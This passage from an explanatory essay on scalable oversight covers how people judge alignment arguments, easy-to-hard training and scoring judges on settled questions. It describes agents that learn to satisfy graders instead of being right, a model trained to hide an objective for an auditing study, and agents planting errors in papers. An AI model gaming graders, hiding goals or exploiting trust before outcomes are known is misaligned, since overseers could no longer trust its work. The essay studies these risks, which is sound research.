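Jacob Pfau, who later co-authored a paper with Bowkis and colleagues, challenged this in a comment under Leike's post, which *Scalable oversight at Resolution* reprints. He argued that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that a field where one model or a few related ones did the research would lose this protection. He added that every part of a project involves judgement, from how an agent structures its code to which patterns it flags, so nobody can isolate the fuzzy parts and check only those.

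Leike agreed that the shared errors were a worry. He expects a period in which people still evaluate the important results and can instruct the agents in ways that get around such errors. He replied that most of the many small judgement calls "arguably don't matter that much". He named improving performance on fuzzy tasks as one of the plan's biggest weak points. On systems well beyond human level, he said only that the automated researcher would have to work out how to get there.

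Pfau also worried that agents will read and write so much research that they develop a sense of what is productive that they can't put into words. A team would then have to let that sense guide the research or give up much of the speed gained from using agents. Leike's answer works best while agents are no better than the people who review them, so the disagreement is largely about how long that period lasts and whether the team would notice when it ends.

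### How well do people judge such arguments?

Direct measurements of how well judges assess conceptual questions are scarce because these questions rarely have known answers to score against. The closest measurements are of related skills.

In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each paper they sent to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of these in the first paper, and short training courses made little difference. The errors were all in the text the reviewers were given, and they concerned the design and reporting of trials, about which experts largely agree, so there is no reason to expect reviewers to do better on an argument about future AI systems.

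In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people, some with strong forecasting records and others with expertise in particular risks, debated threats to humanity for months. The median forecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The groups barely converged after reading each other's arguments. In a later study of 22 people chosen because they disagreed, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptical group gave 0.12%, after weeks of discussion. The two sides can't both be well calibrated, but these gaps don't show who is right.

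In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues built a set of questions to test how language models reason about decisions in which somebody else has predicted what the chooser will do. Philosophers disagree about the right choice in such cases, so the researchers wrote questions that have one correct answer whichever theory is true, such as questions about what a given theory recommends. They asked separately which theory a model favoured, and more capable models leaned towards one of the theories. A test like this can show that a model reasons accurately within a theory, but agreement among capable models doesn't establish that the theory is right.

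### Splitting an argument into parts

Splitting an argument into steps helps readers find the ones that need attention, as in the table about the detector. How much it improves the verdict depends on the hardest step. Suppose an argument has ten steps, and a judge assesses nine of them correctly 99% of the time and the tenth only 60% of the time. If the argument fails at the tenth step, the judge will still accept it 37% of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin. If the tenth step can be replaced with a question the judge gets right 90% of the time, the figure drops to 9%.

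Dividing some steps into smaller questions does not make them easier to check. Carlsmith doubts that a large crowd of untrained workers could assess new work in string theory, even if somebody divided it into small tasks and AI systems debated the details. In the detector argument, a team could divide the fifth step into questions about how aims arise in training and how models store them, but each question is about as contested as the step itself.

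The parts of an overall safety assessment are also hard to combine, because they are probabilities with related errors, not steps in a deductive argument, where the conclusion holds if every step does. Bowkis and colleagues find that no existing oversight method combines them satisfactorily. They suggest testing how well agents predict sets of related events, which would directly measure the ability to combine such probabilities.

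Another proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, then score those studies by how well a different agent can use them to predict the original conclusions. People would have less to read and fewer related errors to combine. But the score rewards agreement with the original research, so if a hundred papers share a false assumption, the highest-scoring studies will reproduce it.

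### Training on easier tasks

Developers can instead train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent meant to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Developers can't easily grade those experiments, so they train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty well, the agent becomes good at predicting the results of flawed tests.

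Carlsmith suggests that if people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train an agent on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success on level 2 would be some reason to expect success on level 3.

An agent that has learned to be right and one that has learned to satisfy graders will look alike wherever the graders are nearly always right. Suppose graders err on 1% of level 2 problems and 40% of level 3 problems. The two agents would have a 37% chance of giving the same answers to all of 100 level 2 problems, but would differ on about 40 of 100 level 3 problems. More level 2 problems would eventually separate the agents, but only if someone later learned where the graders had gone wrong. The most useful training and test questions are therefore those on which graders were confident and mistaken.

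### Scoring judges on questions that were later settled

Bowkis and colleagues suggest drawing such questions from past research projects that finished after an agent's training data ends, so that the agent can't know the results. They also suggest using questions that only experts can answer, to measure how much a review method helps non-experts.

Scoring also gives an agent a reason to report its real confidence in claims that would otherwise be cheap talk. Suppose its penalty is the square of the gap between its stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An agent that believes a claim has a 60% chance of being true expects a penalty of 0.24 if it reports 60%, and 0.33 if it reports 90%. The incentive disappears if nobody learns the outcome, and it can be too weak if the agent gains enough from the team's trust before the outcome is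 known.

Safety assessments need judges who are reliable about rare events, and establishing that reliability takes many settled questions. Suppose a judge claims 99% confidence on each of 100 questions, and the team passes any judge who makes at most three mistakes. A judge who is right 99% of the time passes 98% of the time, but one who is right only 95% of the time still passes 26% of the time. Questions that share an assumption provide less information than their number suggests.

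Settled questions are also an unrepresentative sample. Most were settled because somebody could run an experiment, so in Carlsmith's terms they come from normal science. A judge's good record on them is a reason to trust that judge on similar questions, but it does not show whether the judge is reliable on conceptual ones.

Researchers can test auditing methods on problems they planted themselves, because they then know the correct answer. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise for research, in which one group has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another group looks for them with an agent's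 help.

Planted cases could also measure the shared flaw in the earlier example. If a team ran its three tests on 60 models with planted problems, and the tests had a 5% chance of all missing the problem in each model, the team would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such miss. Finding none would be good evidence against a shared flaw of that size, at least for the kinds of problem the team knew how to plant.

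The forecasting tournament is a small test of whether a good record helps with the larger questions. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the short-term forecasts that had come due and found that both forecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Forecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But accuracy on the settled questions had little relation to people's beliefs about the risk of extinction from AI, so the scores gave no strong reason to prefer either side's estimate of that risk.
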